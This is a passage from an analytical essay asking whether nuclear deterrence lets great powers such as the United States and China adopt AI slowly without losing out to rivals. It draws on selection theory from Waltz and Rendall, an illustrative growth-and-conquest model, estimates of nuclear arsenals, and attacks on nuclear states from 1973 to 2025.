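# Whether Nuclear Deterrence Weakens Competitive Selection among Great Powers

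## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Competitive selection among states is the process by which rivalry makes some kinds of state more common, or more powerful, than others. In the debate over artificial intelligence, the idea supports a gloomy prediction that governments will hand more military and administrative work to AI systems, even ones they do not fully trust, because those that hold back will lose to rivals that do not. But a state that can retaliate against any attack with nuclear weapons is very hard to conquer, so perhaps it can adopt AI slowly, keep people in jobs that a machine would do faster, and still survive.

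The question matters because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. If their arsenals allow them to develop AI slowly, they have more choice about whether to race than is commonly argued.

### The claim that rivalry forces delegation

Delegation to AI means giving AI systems tasks or decisions that people in the military or the state would otherwise handle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over their own institutions step by step, presents a careful version of the claim that rivalry forces states to delegate. On this account, a country that runs its defence, economy and regulation through people could fall behind one that gives AI systems more power, and the advantages of moving first push states to adopt AI early. Delegation would weaken people's political influence, because states now need them as taxpayers,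 soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. A state that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them. The paper also describes two incentives that nuclear arsenals do not weaken, because neither depends on foreign rivals. Delegation can make administration cheaper, and it can tighten control over the machinery of government, since an AI system that works as intended does not take bribes or build a power base of its own.

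*Keep the Future Human* (2023) states the competitive part of the argument most bluntly, predicting that people in every competitive arena will cede control "not because those participants want to, but because they cannot afford not to". One of its examples is a commander who faces an enemy with AI-enhanced command and control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) traces the pressure to the lack of any authority above states, which leads them to guard their relative power for safety, and says AI could give one state the means to dominate its rivals. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), leaders may automate warfare even while they understand the danger, because each step makes sense for the nation that takes it. Its precedent is the Cold War arms race, which is a problem for anyone who expects nuclear weapons to calm competition, because both rivals had them.

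These statements combine two mechanisms. The first is a filter, in which states that delegate too little shrink or drop out, whatever their leaders think. The second is anticipation, in which leaders foresee that outcome and delegate beforehand, so the pressure can work even if no state falls. Most of the writers above have anticipation in mind, and under anticipation governments' fears matter as much as the real odds of defeat. War itself may add to the pressure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that military threat makes speed and autonomy seem more valuable, and so makes decision-makers more willing to give AI systems risky permissions, such as access to sensitive military data. This remains a hypothesis, and the paper's strongest case for it concerns fragile states in long wars.

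A military can delegate to a system in degrees, letting it sort information for an officer, recommend an action, or carry one out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a current example of the second degree. It describes command software from defence contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. A soldier may still approve the proposal, but the software has chosen which options the soldier sees.

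The second example is nuclear forces, which appear to delegate much less to AI. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, report the working assumption that AI in these forces mainly handles support work: predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring. AI is thought to have no role in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an Arms Control Association editorial, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems, but does not give enough detail to show how far they have got. One link between conventional and nuclear systems is already American policy. The Pentagon's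 plan for a single network across all its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to interpret incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that it includes an effort to connect nuclear command to that network.

### The reply and its four premises

The core of the nuclear reply is that, so long as deterrence holds, even a large lead in AI will not necessarily let one nuclear power dominate another. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers and produces a podcast. They argue that a state risks nuclear war if it presses a nuclear rival on something vital, such as the rival's territory or the survival of its regime. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia. The American economy is about fifteen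 times larger than Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russia cares about enough.

That argument concerns what a leader in AI can impose on a laggard. It does not yet show that the laggard will feel free to delegate less. To get there the reply needs four premises:

1. Selection on states works mainly through conquest.
2. A secure second strike, meaning the ability to do unacceptable damage in return after absorbing a nuclear attack, prevents conquest.
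3. States know this, and therefore feel less pressure to adopt AI.
4. AI will not take the secure second strike away.

If all four hold, a nuclear power that keeps people in charge may be less efficient as a result, but it will not disappear, and its leaders can act on that knowledge. Rivalry still pushes such a state towards delegation, but less than it would without the weapons. This conclusion covers only nine countries directly and some of their allies indirectly.

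The premise about conquest is the least obvious of the four, because a country can lose wealth, partners and imitators without losing any territory. If selection works mostly through such losses, a nuclear arsenal protects a country from conquest but not from the main form of selection.

The oldest of these claims is that a secure second strike prevents conquest. It belongs to the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that mutual second-strike forces make great-power war unwinnable and should calm competition. In *The Nuclear Revolution*, a survey of that debate, the US Air Force officer Porter presents the case through the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis. Waltz held that nuclear weapons cancel conventional superiority, because the stronger side risks a nuclear strike if it escalates. Jervis inferred that the military balance would lose much of its influence on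 political outcomes. Their critics Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reply that nuclear states still run arms races, form alliances and compete for strategic territory. The arms races undermine the third premise, since these governments plainly did not relax, but they do less damage to the second, because two states may arm heavily against each other even when neither could conquer the other.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, comes closest to directly supporting that premise. He argues that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He acknowledges that evidence is still scarce, and his claim covers only the nuclear domain, so it leaves open whether the same confidence would slow the automation of an army, a tax office or an arms factory. A government could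 easily be cautious about AI in its nuclear forces while automating quickly elsewhere. Horowitz notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons, but those statements do not commit them to restraint anywhere else.

The last premise is a forecast about technology, and to see what could falsify it one needs to know how a second strike survives.

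### How a second strike survives, and how it could fail

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act by convincing it that the act will fail, cause it unacceptable losses or bring a punishment that outweighs any gain. In nuclear strategy, a first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear exchange, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation. A state deters a first strike with the weapons that would survive it, so a small arsenal that an enemy cannot find may deter better than a large one that the enemy can find.

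States protect their weapons by hardening them, moving them or hiding them, and the United States spreads its own across three kinds of force, known as a triad:

- **Land-based missiles.** A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds a missile. It cannot move, so an enemy can learn its position, but it takes an accurate and powerful warhead to destroy it. Russia and China also put missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks that travel by road and hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. The United States has none, according to Winter-Levy, because the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles on its roads.
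- **Missile submarines.** These can stay submerged for months in water that blocks radar, and specialists generally regard them as the most survivable force. By the estimates of Kristensen and Korda, an American submarine can carry 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so one boat that escaped an attack could answer with 80 to 100.
- **Bombers.** Aircraft can disperse to other airfields in a crisis, but they are exposed on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025 and left a fleet of about 60, down from about 67.

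The Ukrainian raids also show a limit of the second premise, which is that a state can deter conquest without deterring all attacks. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, struck the nuclear forces of Russia, which has thousands of warheads, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon.

Strategists distinguish between aiming nuclear weapons at cities and counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Cities are large and do not move, so a few surviving warheads are enough to threaten them. Counterforce is much harder because the attacker has to find each weapon and hit it before it moves or fires. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate is called a splendid first strike. A state that cannot achieve this may still pursue damage limitation, which means destroying as much of the enemy's arsenal as possible, knowing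 that some of it will survive.

Lalwani lists three ways to undermine a second strike. One is to destroy the weapons. Another is to disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the satellites, radars, command posts and radio links that warn of attack and carry launch orders. A state that loses its NC3 may have intact missiles but no way to order their use. According to a US Defense Department assessment that Kristensen and Korda cite, Chinese satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, which would probably leave China time to fire back before the first warhead landed.

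The remaining route is missile defence, which uses interceptors to destroy warheads in flight. A defence too weak to stop a full-scale attack could still help an aggressor by stopping the few missiles left after a counterforce strike. Porter observes that the United States has few interceptors today and that Russia probably worries about what later systems might do. The planned American system, Golden Dome, would cost an estimated $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). AI could help with all three routes, most directly by making hidden weapons easier to find.

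Some states rely on extended deterrence, or a nuclear umbrella, which is a nuclear state's promise to protect an ally with its own weapons. The largest nuclear umbrella is NATO's. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 bombs at air bases in Europe, in American custody, for use by American or allied aircraft. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated" against extreme threats to Europe. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact in September 2025, but it is unclear whether the pact extends Pakistan's nuclear protection to Saudi Arabia. Pakistan's defence minister has made conflicting statements about this.

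### The nine nuclear arsenals

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The table gives the stockpiles and the number of warheads already on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Stockpile | Of which deployed | Main means of delivery |
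|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers, many shorter-range weapons |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silo missiles, submarines, bombers, fighter aircraft |
| China | 620 | 34 | Silo and mobile missiles, submarines, a few bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines, fighter aircraft with cruise missiles |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines only |
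| India | 190 | 12 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a few submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | none or very few | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | none or very few | Land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarine-launched cruise missiles |
| North Korea | 60 | none or very few | Land-based missiles |

All these figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to check. New START, the last treaty that obliged Russia and the United States to exchange data on their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their stockpiles.

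The two largest arsenals hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, but the number of warheads a country has is a poor guide to whether it has a secure second strike. Britain has 225 warheads and normally keeps one submarine at sea carrying about 40 of them. Its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack depends on that submarine. Pakistan has three-quarters as many warheads as Britain, stores them apart from their launchers, and has no operational sea-based missile. North Korea has tested missiles that could reach other continents, but there is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for them. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, though it has built hundreds of new silos and now appears to have a missile submarine on patrol almost continuously.

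## Two forms of selection: elimination and loss of influence

Whether selection on states works mainly through conquest, as the nuclear reply assumes, depends on what selection needs in order to operate.

### What selection requires

Selection requires that the members of a population differ in some trait, keep it long enough for it to matter, and do better or worse because of it. This can happen without any member being eliminated. Suppose two supermarket chains share a town's trade equally and one finds a better way of ordering stock. If customers drift towards it for ten years, most of the town's groceries will pass through the better system, even if the other chain never closes a shop.

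Governments already differ in how much work they give to AI, but it is less certain that these differences will last. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that selection cannot occur unless traits are reasonably stable. He finds that stability in states' material resources, institutions and strategic culture, meaning a country's settled beliefs about how to deal with other countries. Software is less stable than any of these. A ministry that refuses an AI system this year can buy it next year, so slow delegation may be temporary. Causes of slow delegation, such as employment law or public demand for human officials to decide claims, could persist. A rival's early lead could persist too, if latecomers cannot catch up by buying the same tools.

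The condition of differential success holds only if the technology works well enough that delegation makes a state richer or stronger, even after counting the failures of the systems it relies on.

Where these conditions hold, selection among states can take two forms. In elimination, a state ceases to exist through conquest, absorption or break-up. In differential influence, every state survives, but some gain wealth, power and imitators at the expense of others. The premise about conquest amounts to a claim that selection happens mainly through elimination.

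### Waltz on selection, and the objection that few states die

Kenneth Waltz, who also held that nuclear weapons cancel conventional superiority, gave the best-known account of selection among states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Rendall traces its logic to economists writing around 1950, including Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman. There was growing evidence that managers did not calculate how to maximise profit, and often could not. The economists answered that the market would produce much the same result anyway, because firms that happened to act profitably would survive and the others would not. Enke compared the surviving firms to houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night, which are no cleverer than the flies dying outside.

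Waltz applied this reasoning to states, arguing that competition weeds out those that handle their security badly and socialisation leads the rest to copy those that do well. As Mearsheimer (2009) stresses in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumes that states often ignore the balance of power and expects the system to punish them when they do.

The theory is therefore about which kinds of state become common or prominent, and Waltz insisted that it could not predict the foreign policy of any particular state. Alchian had said the same about firms. So even if selection favours states that delegate to AI, it doesn't follow that the United States or China must delegate, unless their leaders anticipate the result. Yet the argument about AI usually ends with a claim about what particular governments will have to do.

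Critics soon objected that states hardly ever die, especially since 1945, so selection among them could not be very strict. Rendall lists Robert Keohane and Alexander Wendt among the scholars who raised the point. In *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt (1999) treats natural selection and cultural selection as separate processes, which allows practices to spread without any states dying. The historical record supports the critics. New states have appeared much faster than old ones have vanished, and the deaths have clustered around the wars of the mid-nineteenth century and the two world wars. The count depends partly on definitions. For example, Tanisha Fazal, in her book on state death, records the Netherlands as dying in 1940, though it was restored within a few years.

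Those waves were also a poor test of states' policies. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden had conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany overran. He answered that geography mattered more than finely judged policy. If he is right, elimination was noisy as well as rare, and a noisy process needs many cases before it favours one trait over another.

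A defender of Waltz could say that selection was harsh in earlier centuries and has already removed the unfit. Rendall collects two replies in the notes. The argument cannot explain what would remove a state that changed its ways afterwards, and it assumes that the same traits favoured survival for hundreds of years. The second reply is particularly damaging in the case of AI, because past conquests cannot have selected for a willingness to hand work to AI systems that did not yet exist.

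Waltz gave a better answer in 1986. He pointed out that in a market with a few giant firms, companies seldom go bankrupt but their fortunes still rise and fall, and that great powers are in the same position. Rendall accepts this and notes that it changes what fitness means. A fit state is now one that is likely to rise to the top and stay there, rather than one that is likely to survive.

He therefore defines fitness in international politics as expected influence, and his main example compares Sweden with Prussia. Sweden left the contest among great powers and had about three centuries of relative peace. Prussia rose, fought repeatedly, became the core of Germany, made two bids to dominate Europe and ended in partition. Sweden was more secure, but Prussia did far more to shape the continent. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also dropped out of the top rank and outlived stronger states.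 Rendall argues that it is easy for a state to survive but hard for it to remain a great power.

Rendall's paper argues from theory and uses history as illustration, so it does not measure how strong either form of selection has been. Expected influence is also hard to observe. Rendall avoids circularity by defining fitness as a tendency, so that a fit state can still be unlucky, just as a lion may catch the faster of two gazelles. But with only a handful of great powers in any century, luck and fitness are hard to tell apart. His argument still seriously weakens the premise about conquest, because it describes a form of selection that has operated on great powers through long periods when none was conquered.

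Waltz's views on nuclear weapons fit awkwardly with his theory of selection. An article on the website E-International Relations points out that in his theory of the system, states can be foolish and competition punishes them, while his theory of deterrence assumes that every nuclear state reasons carefully and in the same way. He also thought that once two states have second-strike forces, comparing the size of those forces means little. That removes much of the military reason for worrying about relative strength, and this worry drives competition in the rest of his work. But he did not conclude that competition would end. Waltz (2000) still described a world in which states rely on their own efforts and their alliances for security.

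### Selection on the use of AI

Military–economic adaptationism extends this reasoning from states to technology. According to this theory, economic and military competition limit which combinations of technology and social organisation can last. The theory is meant to explain why technology can seem to drive history even though people choose at every step what to build. Individual engineers, officials and voters have real choices, but across a system of competing societies, a choice that makes a society poorer or weaker is less likely to spread. Nuclear weapons affect the military part of this pressure but have little to do with the economic part.

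*Gradual Disempowerment* emphasizes the economic part, or something broader. It attributes the loss of human influence mainly to machines becoming more competitive than people in almost every function of society, including labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. This loss does not require any AI system to seek power or several systems to share a plan. Much of this selection happens within countries, as employers, ministries and customers choose between people and machines, and it would continue without any foreign rival.

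Selection can also act on AI systems. Developers produce many versions, build the next generation from the ones that do well and drop those that customers reject. Traits that win users or contracts would become more common whether or not they were good for the public. This could all happen within one country, and nuclear deterrence does not affect it, except perhaps indirectly, if a government that feels safe from attack is more willing to regulate its own firms.

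Rendall's work suggests one way a less competitive arrangement can last. He argues that selection acts on politicians within states as well as on states. Voters mostly want security, so democracies tend to pass up wars that might have increased their influence, and one might expect them to lose out to more aggressive rivals. To explain why they have not, he compares them to worker-managed firms. These firms do not simply maximise profit, yet research suggests that they fail no more often than ordinary firms and are rare because few people start them. Workers who share in the earnings have more reason to work hard and need less supervision. Rendall thinks democracies have had a similar productivity advantage, which has made up for their weaker effort to expand.

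A state that kept people in charge would need some advantage of that kind. Perhaps its officials would catch errors that an automated system repeats thousands of times, or its citizens would cooperate more readily with a government that depended on them. Nobody has shown that such benefits would be large enough, and they would shrink as AI improved if *Gradual Disempowerment* is right that machines will outperform people at nearly everything.

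### A model of growth and conquest

A simple model can show how much of the pressure an arsenal might remove. Let a state begin at size 1, where size stands for whatever gives it weight in the world, such as the output of its economy. Each year it grows by a proportion g and runs a risk h of conquest, which would reduce its size to zero. Its expected size after t years is:

E(t) = (1 − h)^t × (1 + g)^t

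The part with h is the chance that the state still exists, and the part with g is how large it will be if it does.

In the model, two states start at equal size. One keeps people in most jobs and grows at 2 per cent a year, while the other hands the work to AI and grows at 6 per cent. These growth rates are invented, like all the model's figures. With no risk of conquest, after 30 years the slower state is 1.81 times its original size and the faster one is 5.74 times. The slower state's share of their combined size has fallen from half to about 24 per cent, although it is richer than ever and nobody has attacked it.

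If only the slower state faces a 2 per cent risk of conquest each year, its chance of lasting 30 years is 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent. Its expected size is then 0.55 × 1.81, or about 0.99 times its starting size, so the risk almost exactly cancels 30 years of growth.

Suppose next that it acquires a secure arsenal and h falls to zero. To see how much this helps, it is convenient to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, so that growth and conquest each contribute a separate amount. The yearly gap in log fitness between the two states is:

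[ln(1.06) − ln(1.02)] − ln(0.98) = 0.0385 + 0.0202 = 0.0587

Growth accounts for 0.0385 of the gap and conquest for 0.0202. The arsenal therefore removes about a third of the slower state's disadvantage and leaves the other two-thirds in place. Different inputs give very different answers:

| Slower state's growth | Rival's growth | Yearly risk of conquest | Chance of surviving 30 years | Part of the gap an arsenal removes |
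|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 2% | 55% | 34% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 86% | 12% |
| 2% | 3% | 2% | 55% | 67% |

The size of the conquest risk is the easiest assumption to question. A risk of 2 per cent a year means a 45 per cent chance of conquest within 30 years, far higher than the record of the last eight decades suggests for an ordinary state, though a large country with a hostile and much stronger neighbour might face a higher one. With growth rates of 2 and 6 per cent, conquest becomes the larger of the two pressures only when the yearly risk exceeds about 3.8 per cent.

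The model's assumption that the growth gap stays fixed for three decades is just as uncertain. If the slower state copied its rival after ten years and then matched its growth rate, it would keep about 40 per cent of the total instead of 24. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, objects that these accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress, and a constant gap of four percentage points rests on a similar assumption. Traits can also help at first and do harm later. Rendall's example is the extreme nationalism of Germany and Japan in the 1930s, which let them mobilise quickly but then united enough enemies to defeat them. Similarly, a state that delegated fast could grow quickly at first but be left with systems it could not repair or control.

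The model also treats growth and conquest as unrelated, which probably understates the effect of an arsenal. Without nuclear weapons, a state that falls behind economically becomes easier to invade. Suppose the slower state is safe until its rival is twice its size, which takes about 18 years, and then faces a 4 per cent risk of conquest each year. Its chance of surviving to year 30 is about 61 per cent, and all of the danger comes from having been outgrown. A secure arsenal would prevent falling behind from raising the risk of conquest. The model also ignores the land and people a conqueror would gain, which would add to its size.

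A government will also fear a 45 per cent chance of destruction more than an economy that is 45 per cent smaller, although both reduce the state's expected size equally. Removing the risk of conquest removes only a third of the selection in the model, but it could relieve much more than a third of the fear that leads governments to delegate in advance. The nuclear reply is stronger as a claim about what leaders fear than as a claim about which states will shape the world.

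### Which losses an arsenal can block

A state can lose to its rivals when they outgrow it, coerce it, attract more imitators or absorb it, and nuclear weapons protect against some of these better than others.

Deterrence was designed to prevent a state from being absorbed by force, though how reliably it does so is a separate question. An arsenal offers much less protection against the other ways a state can end. A state may merge with another by agreement, or break up because its regions or its elite no longer want it, and in either case there is no sensible target for retaliation.

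Coercion is harder to classify, because it depends on the threat and on the demand. A nuclear state can resist a rival that demands territory under threat of invasion. But if the rival cuts off the state's supply of advanced chips, shuts it out of a payment system or closes a market, a nuclear threat is hard to believe, since carrying it out would risk national destruction over a commercial loss. In the undergraduate honours thesis *Second-Strike Nuclear Forces and Neorealist Theory*, Lombard argues from this difference that nuclear states turn their rivalry towards economic power, because nuclear weapons are a sure guarantee against military threats and no equivalent exists for economic ones. The guarantee is less sure than Lombard claims, as the Ukrainian raids on Russian bombers showed, but the contrast between the two kinds of threat is sound.

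The distinction also matters for why governments adopt new technology. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up adoption, because they don't want to be vulnerable to attack or coercion. A nuclear arsenal deters attack and some coercion, but a government that mainly feared economic pressure would have nearly as much reason to adopt AI after building nuclear weapons as before.

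Nuclear weapons do almost nothing to keep a state from being outgrown by its rivals. A government could in theory threaten nuclear war to stop a rival's economy from growing, but it would have to be ready to start one over another country's growth rate. In peacetime, the faster-growing economy buys more, invests more and sets more of the terms on which others trade.

A government also cannot deter other countries from copying its rival. Rendall distinguishes two ways a state's traits can spread. It can found new states, which he calls having babies, or other states can copy it, which he calls having students. Britain's colonies in North America grew into a great power, though he regards this as the only indisputable case of the first kind. Students matter more. Napoleonic France showed what nationalism could do for an army, Germany copied it, and a united Germany then eclipsed France. Delegation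 to AI could also spread through governments copying an early success, even if the first country to try it later declined.

Rendall defines fitness as relative, so a slow adopter loses influence only if others move faster. If every major power delegated at the same modest pace, none would fall behind for that reason. A state could also accept a smaller role in return for a quieter life, as Sweden did, and a nuclear arsenal would make that choice safer than it was for Sweden. Rendall's theory suggests that few great powers will do this, because states content to lose influence seldom become great powers or remain so for long. He gives the example of Russia, whose nuclear deterrent is so large that he finds it hard to see how NATO or the European Union threatened its survival. Western policy did threaten its influence, however, and Russia went to war. Rendall does not claim that his theory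 explains that particular decision, and other accounts of the war give more weight to Russian fears about security.

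## Does a secure second strike prevent conquest?

Nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. That record fits the second premise of the nuclear reply, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because enemies have invaded, bombed and raided nuclear states several times, and conquest of states without nuclear weapons also became rare after 1945.

### How retaliation makes conquest a bad bet

A state that wants to conquer a nuclear rival can either destroy the rival's arsenal and then invade, or invade with conventional forces and gamble that the rival will never use its nuclear weapons. A secure second strike rules out the first option.

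The second option is harder to rule out. If the invader has nuclear weapons too, a defender that fires first can expect a nuclear reply, so carrying out its threat looks suicidal. Waltz argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the threat deters even an attacker that doubts it. A state can sensibly start a conventional war if it will probably win, but before attacking a nuclear state it needs to be almost certain that the defender will not retaliate, because it could lose so much more than it could gain.

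Some simple arithmetic makes the point clearer. Let V be the value of the conquest to the attacker, L the loss it would suffer from retaliation, and p the chance that the defender retaliates. Even if the invasion itself is sure to succeed, it pays only when:

V > p × L

If losing several cities would be a hundred times as bad for the attacker as the conquest would be good, the attacker should hold back whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent, so a defender that is 95 per cent likely to do nothing could still deter it.

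Waltz concludes that a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of its population and at least half of its industry. Waltz thought such estimates absurdly high. The hard case for his argument was China in the 1970s, which had inaccurate missiles and obsolete bombers. One analyst believed that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of these weapons. Waltz argued that "virtually all" was not good enough, because no Soviet goal in China was worth losing Vladivostok and Novosibirsk, and perhaps then Moscow. He notes that in 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest.

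Jervis based his theory of the nuclear revolution on the same logic. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he also predicted that crises between the superpowers would be rare and that the status quo would be fairly easy to maintain. Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* collects reassessments of the book from thirty years later, with a reply from Jervis.

In his reply, Jervis concedes that he had assumed both superpowers' forces were secure. The United States had made secret advances in hunting Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet warning system was weaker than he had realised. Leaders on both sides still treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster. If he is right, an attacker's doubts can protect a state whose second strike is not fully secure. But the state's safety then depends partly on its rivals' beliefs, which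 a new technology could change before it changed the real odds of a successful attack.

### Resolve and economic strength

If neither side can win a nuclear war, the outcome of a dispute between them depends on which side will run the greater risk. Waltz calls this the "balance of resolve", a phrase he takes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. A state will usually care more about keeping its own territory than an attacker cares about taking it, and both sides know this. Jervis adds in the roundtable that the challenger has to start the crisis, and that even a limited demand makes the defender wonder where the challenger will stop.

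Winter-Levy makes the same argument in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he calls it a "balance of nerves". His fifteen-to-one comparison of the American and Russian economies rests on this reasoning. Economic sanctions, for example, did not end Russia's war in Ukraine in its first four years.

The economic gap is far wider in Korea, where the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the two allies have not been able to make North Korea disarm. This shows how little leverage wealth gives when a state's survival is at stake. It is weaker evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons, because the United States also did not invade North Korea between the armistice of 1953 and the first North Korean nuclear test in 2006. Throughout that period, North Korea could shell Seoul with artillery and had a defence treaty with China.

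### What an arsenal covers

Waltz limits his claim to what unambiguously belongs to the defender. An arsenal protects the homeland and protects the regime from foreign overthrow, though not from collapse at home. He thinks nobody can demand unconditional surrender from a nuclear state, because nobody wants to make one desperate.

Other interests get much less protection. Where a territorial claim is disputed, he writes, "deterrent writs do not run". Distant wars are also relatively safe to fight. The United States could fight for years in South-East Asia because neither victory nor defeat there would have had much effect on its contest with the Soviet Union. Client states are exposed too. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that Vietnam conquered Cambodia, an ally of China, and that China then attacked Vietnam, an ally of the Soviet Union. Trade gets the least protection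 because few people would believe a nuclear threat over a commercial loss.

This boundary makes the theory hard to test, because after any attack on a nuclear state a supporter of the theory can say that the target was not vital. Anyone testing it therefore has to state the prediction before examining the attacks. If Waltz is right, attackers should mostly aim at land outside the recognised homeland, and those that enter the homeland should stop well short of threatening the state itself.

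### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Six cases provide a test. In all of them the nuclear state replied with conventional forces.

| Date | Attack | Target | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Egypt and Syria on Israel | Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967 | Israeli counter-offensives on both fronts |
| April 1982 | Argentina on Britain | The Falkland Islands, about 8,000 miles from Britain | A naval task force retook the islands |
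| Spring 1999 | Pakistan on India | Mountain posts near Kargil, on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir | India retook most of the posts without crossing the line |
| August 2024 | Ukraine on Russia | Part of Russia's Kursk region | Russia, with North Korean troops, retook almost all of it by spring 2025 |
| May 2025 | India and Pakistan on each other | Targets deep inside both countries | Each side struck back until a ceasefire after four days |
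| June 2025 | Ukraine on Russia | Strategic bombers at Russian air bases | Russia launched 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv |

The first three attacks were on occupied, distant or disputed land, as Waltz would expect. Argentina correctly bet that Britain would not use nuclear weapons over islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, but Britain was able to retake them because it had a capable navy.

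The 1973 war is a less clear case. Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights, and Jervis observes that Israel had no good reason to be confident the Syrians would stop there. Waltz uses Egypt's part in the war to show that a government may attack for political reasons without expecting to win. The threat of retaliation can still deter such a government, but the difficulty of winning will not.

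Vipin Narang, who studies the nuclear strategies of regional powers, counts Kargil as a failure of deterrence. D'Ambruoso, in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, replies that Pakistan sent a limited number of men in unmarked uniforms, which suggests that India's conventional superiority and nuclear arsenal deterred anything bolder. But any state that wanted to seize mountain posts by stealth would have used a small force in disguise, so this doesn't settle whether deterrence worked. India's conduct in the crisis of 2001–02 is better evidence for his view. He argues that India stopped at the dividing line because it could not credibly promise to stop short of total victory once its army had crossed, which made a Pakistani nuclear response believable.

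Kursk is the most awkward case for Waltz. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent an army into the undisputed territory of Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, and held part of it for months. But at its peak Ukraine held less than one ten-thousandth of Russia, and it had no prospect of reaching Moscow or bringing down the government. So nuclear use seems to become likely only when an invasion comes closer to threatening the state's survival, rather than as soon as it crosses the border.

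Ukraine's drone raid of June 2025 was an attack on Russia's nuclear deterrent. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) gives the Ukrainian figures of at least ten bombers destroyed and 41 aircraft damaged in total. These losses are heavier than Kristensen and Korda's estimates of the fleet imply. Russia had said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons. The essay groups the raid with the Indian and Pakistani strikes of May 2025 and with Iran's missile attacks on Israel, including one aimed at the Dimona nuclear reactor in March 2026, and concludes that nuclear deterrence is not working.

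That conclusion is too broad, because a state can fail to deter a raid and still be safe from conquest. The essay acknowledges that Russia and NATO have avoided direct war since 2022. It also says that fear of escalation brings in outside powers to end fighting between India and Pakistan, as the United States helped to do in 2025. The raid is more troubling as a precedent, because if enemies can repeatedly strike nuclear forces with cheap conventional weapons, they may slowly wear down the second strike that protects a state from conquest.

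### Gradual encroachment

An attacker could also avoid nuclear retaliation by seizing a few villages, waiting, and then taking a few more. Each loss would be too small to make a nuclear threat believable, but together they could amount to conquest. This is part of a wider problem that Snyder named the stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear stalemate makes it safer to start a conventional conflict.

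This would work if each seizure carried a low enough risk of retaliation. Suppose again that the harm from retaliation would be a hundred times the value of the whole country to the attacker. The attacker would then accept at most a 1 per cent risk of retaliation to take the whole country, so it would not invade if the risk were 20 per cent. Now suppose it divides the country into twenty equal parts. Each part is worth a twentieth as much, so the attacker would accept a risk of at most one in 2,000 for each. If seizing a part carries a risk of one in 10,000, the seizure is worthwhile, and after twenty of them the attacker holds the whole country at a total risk of about 0.2 per cent.

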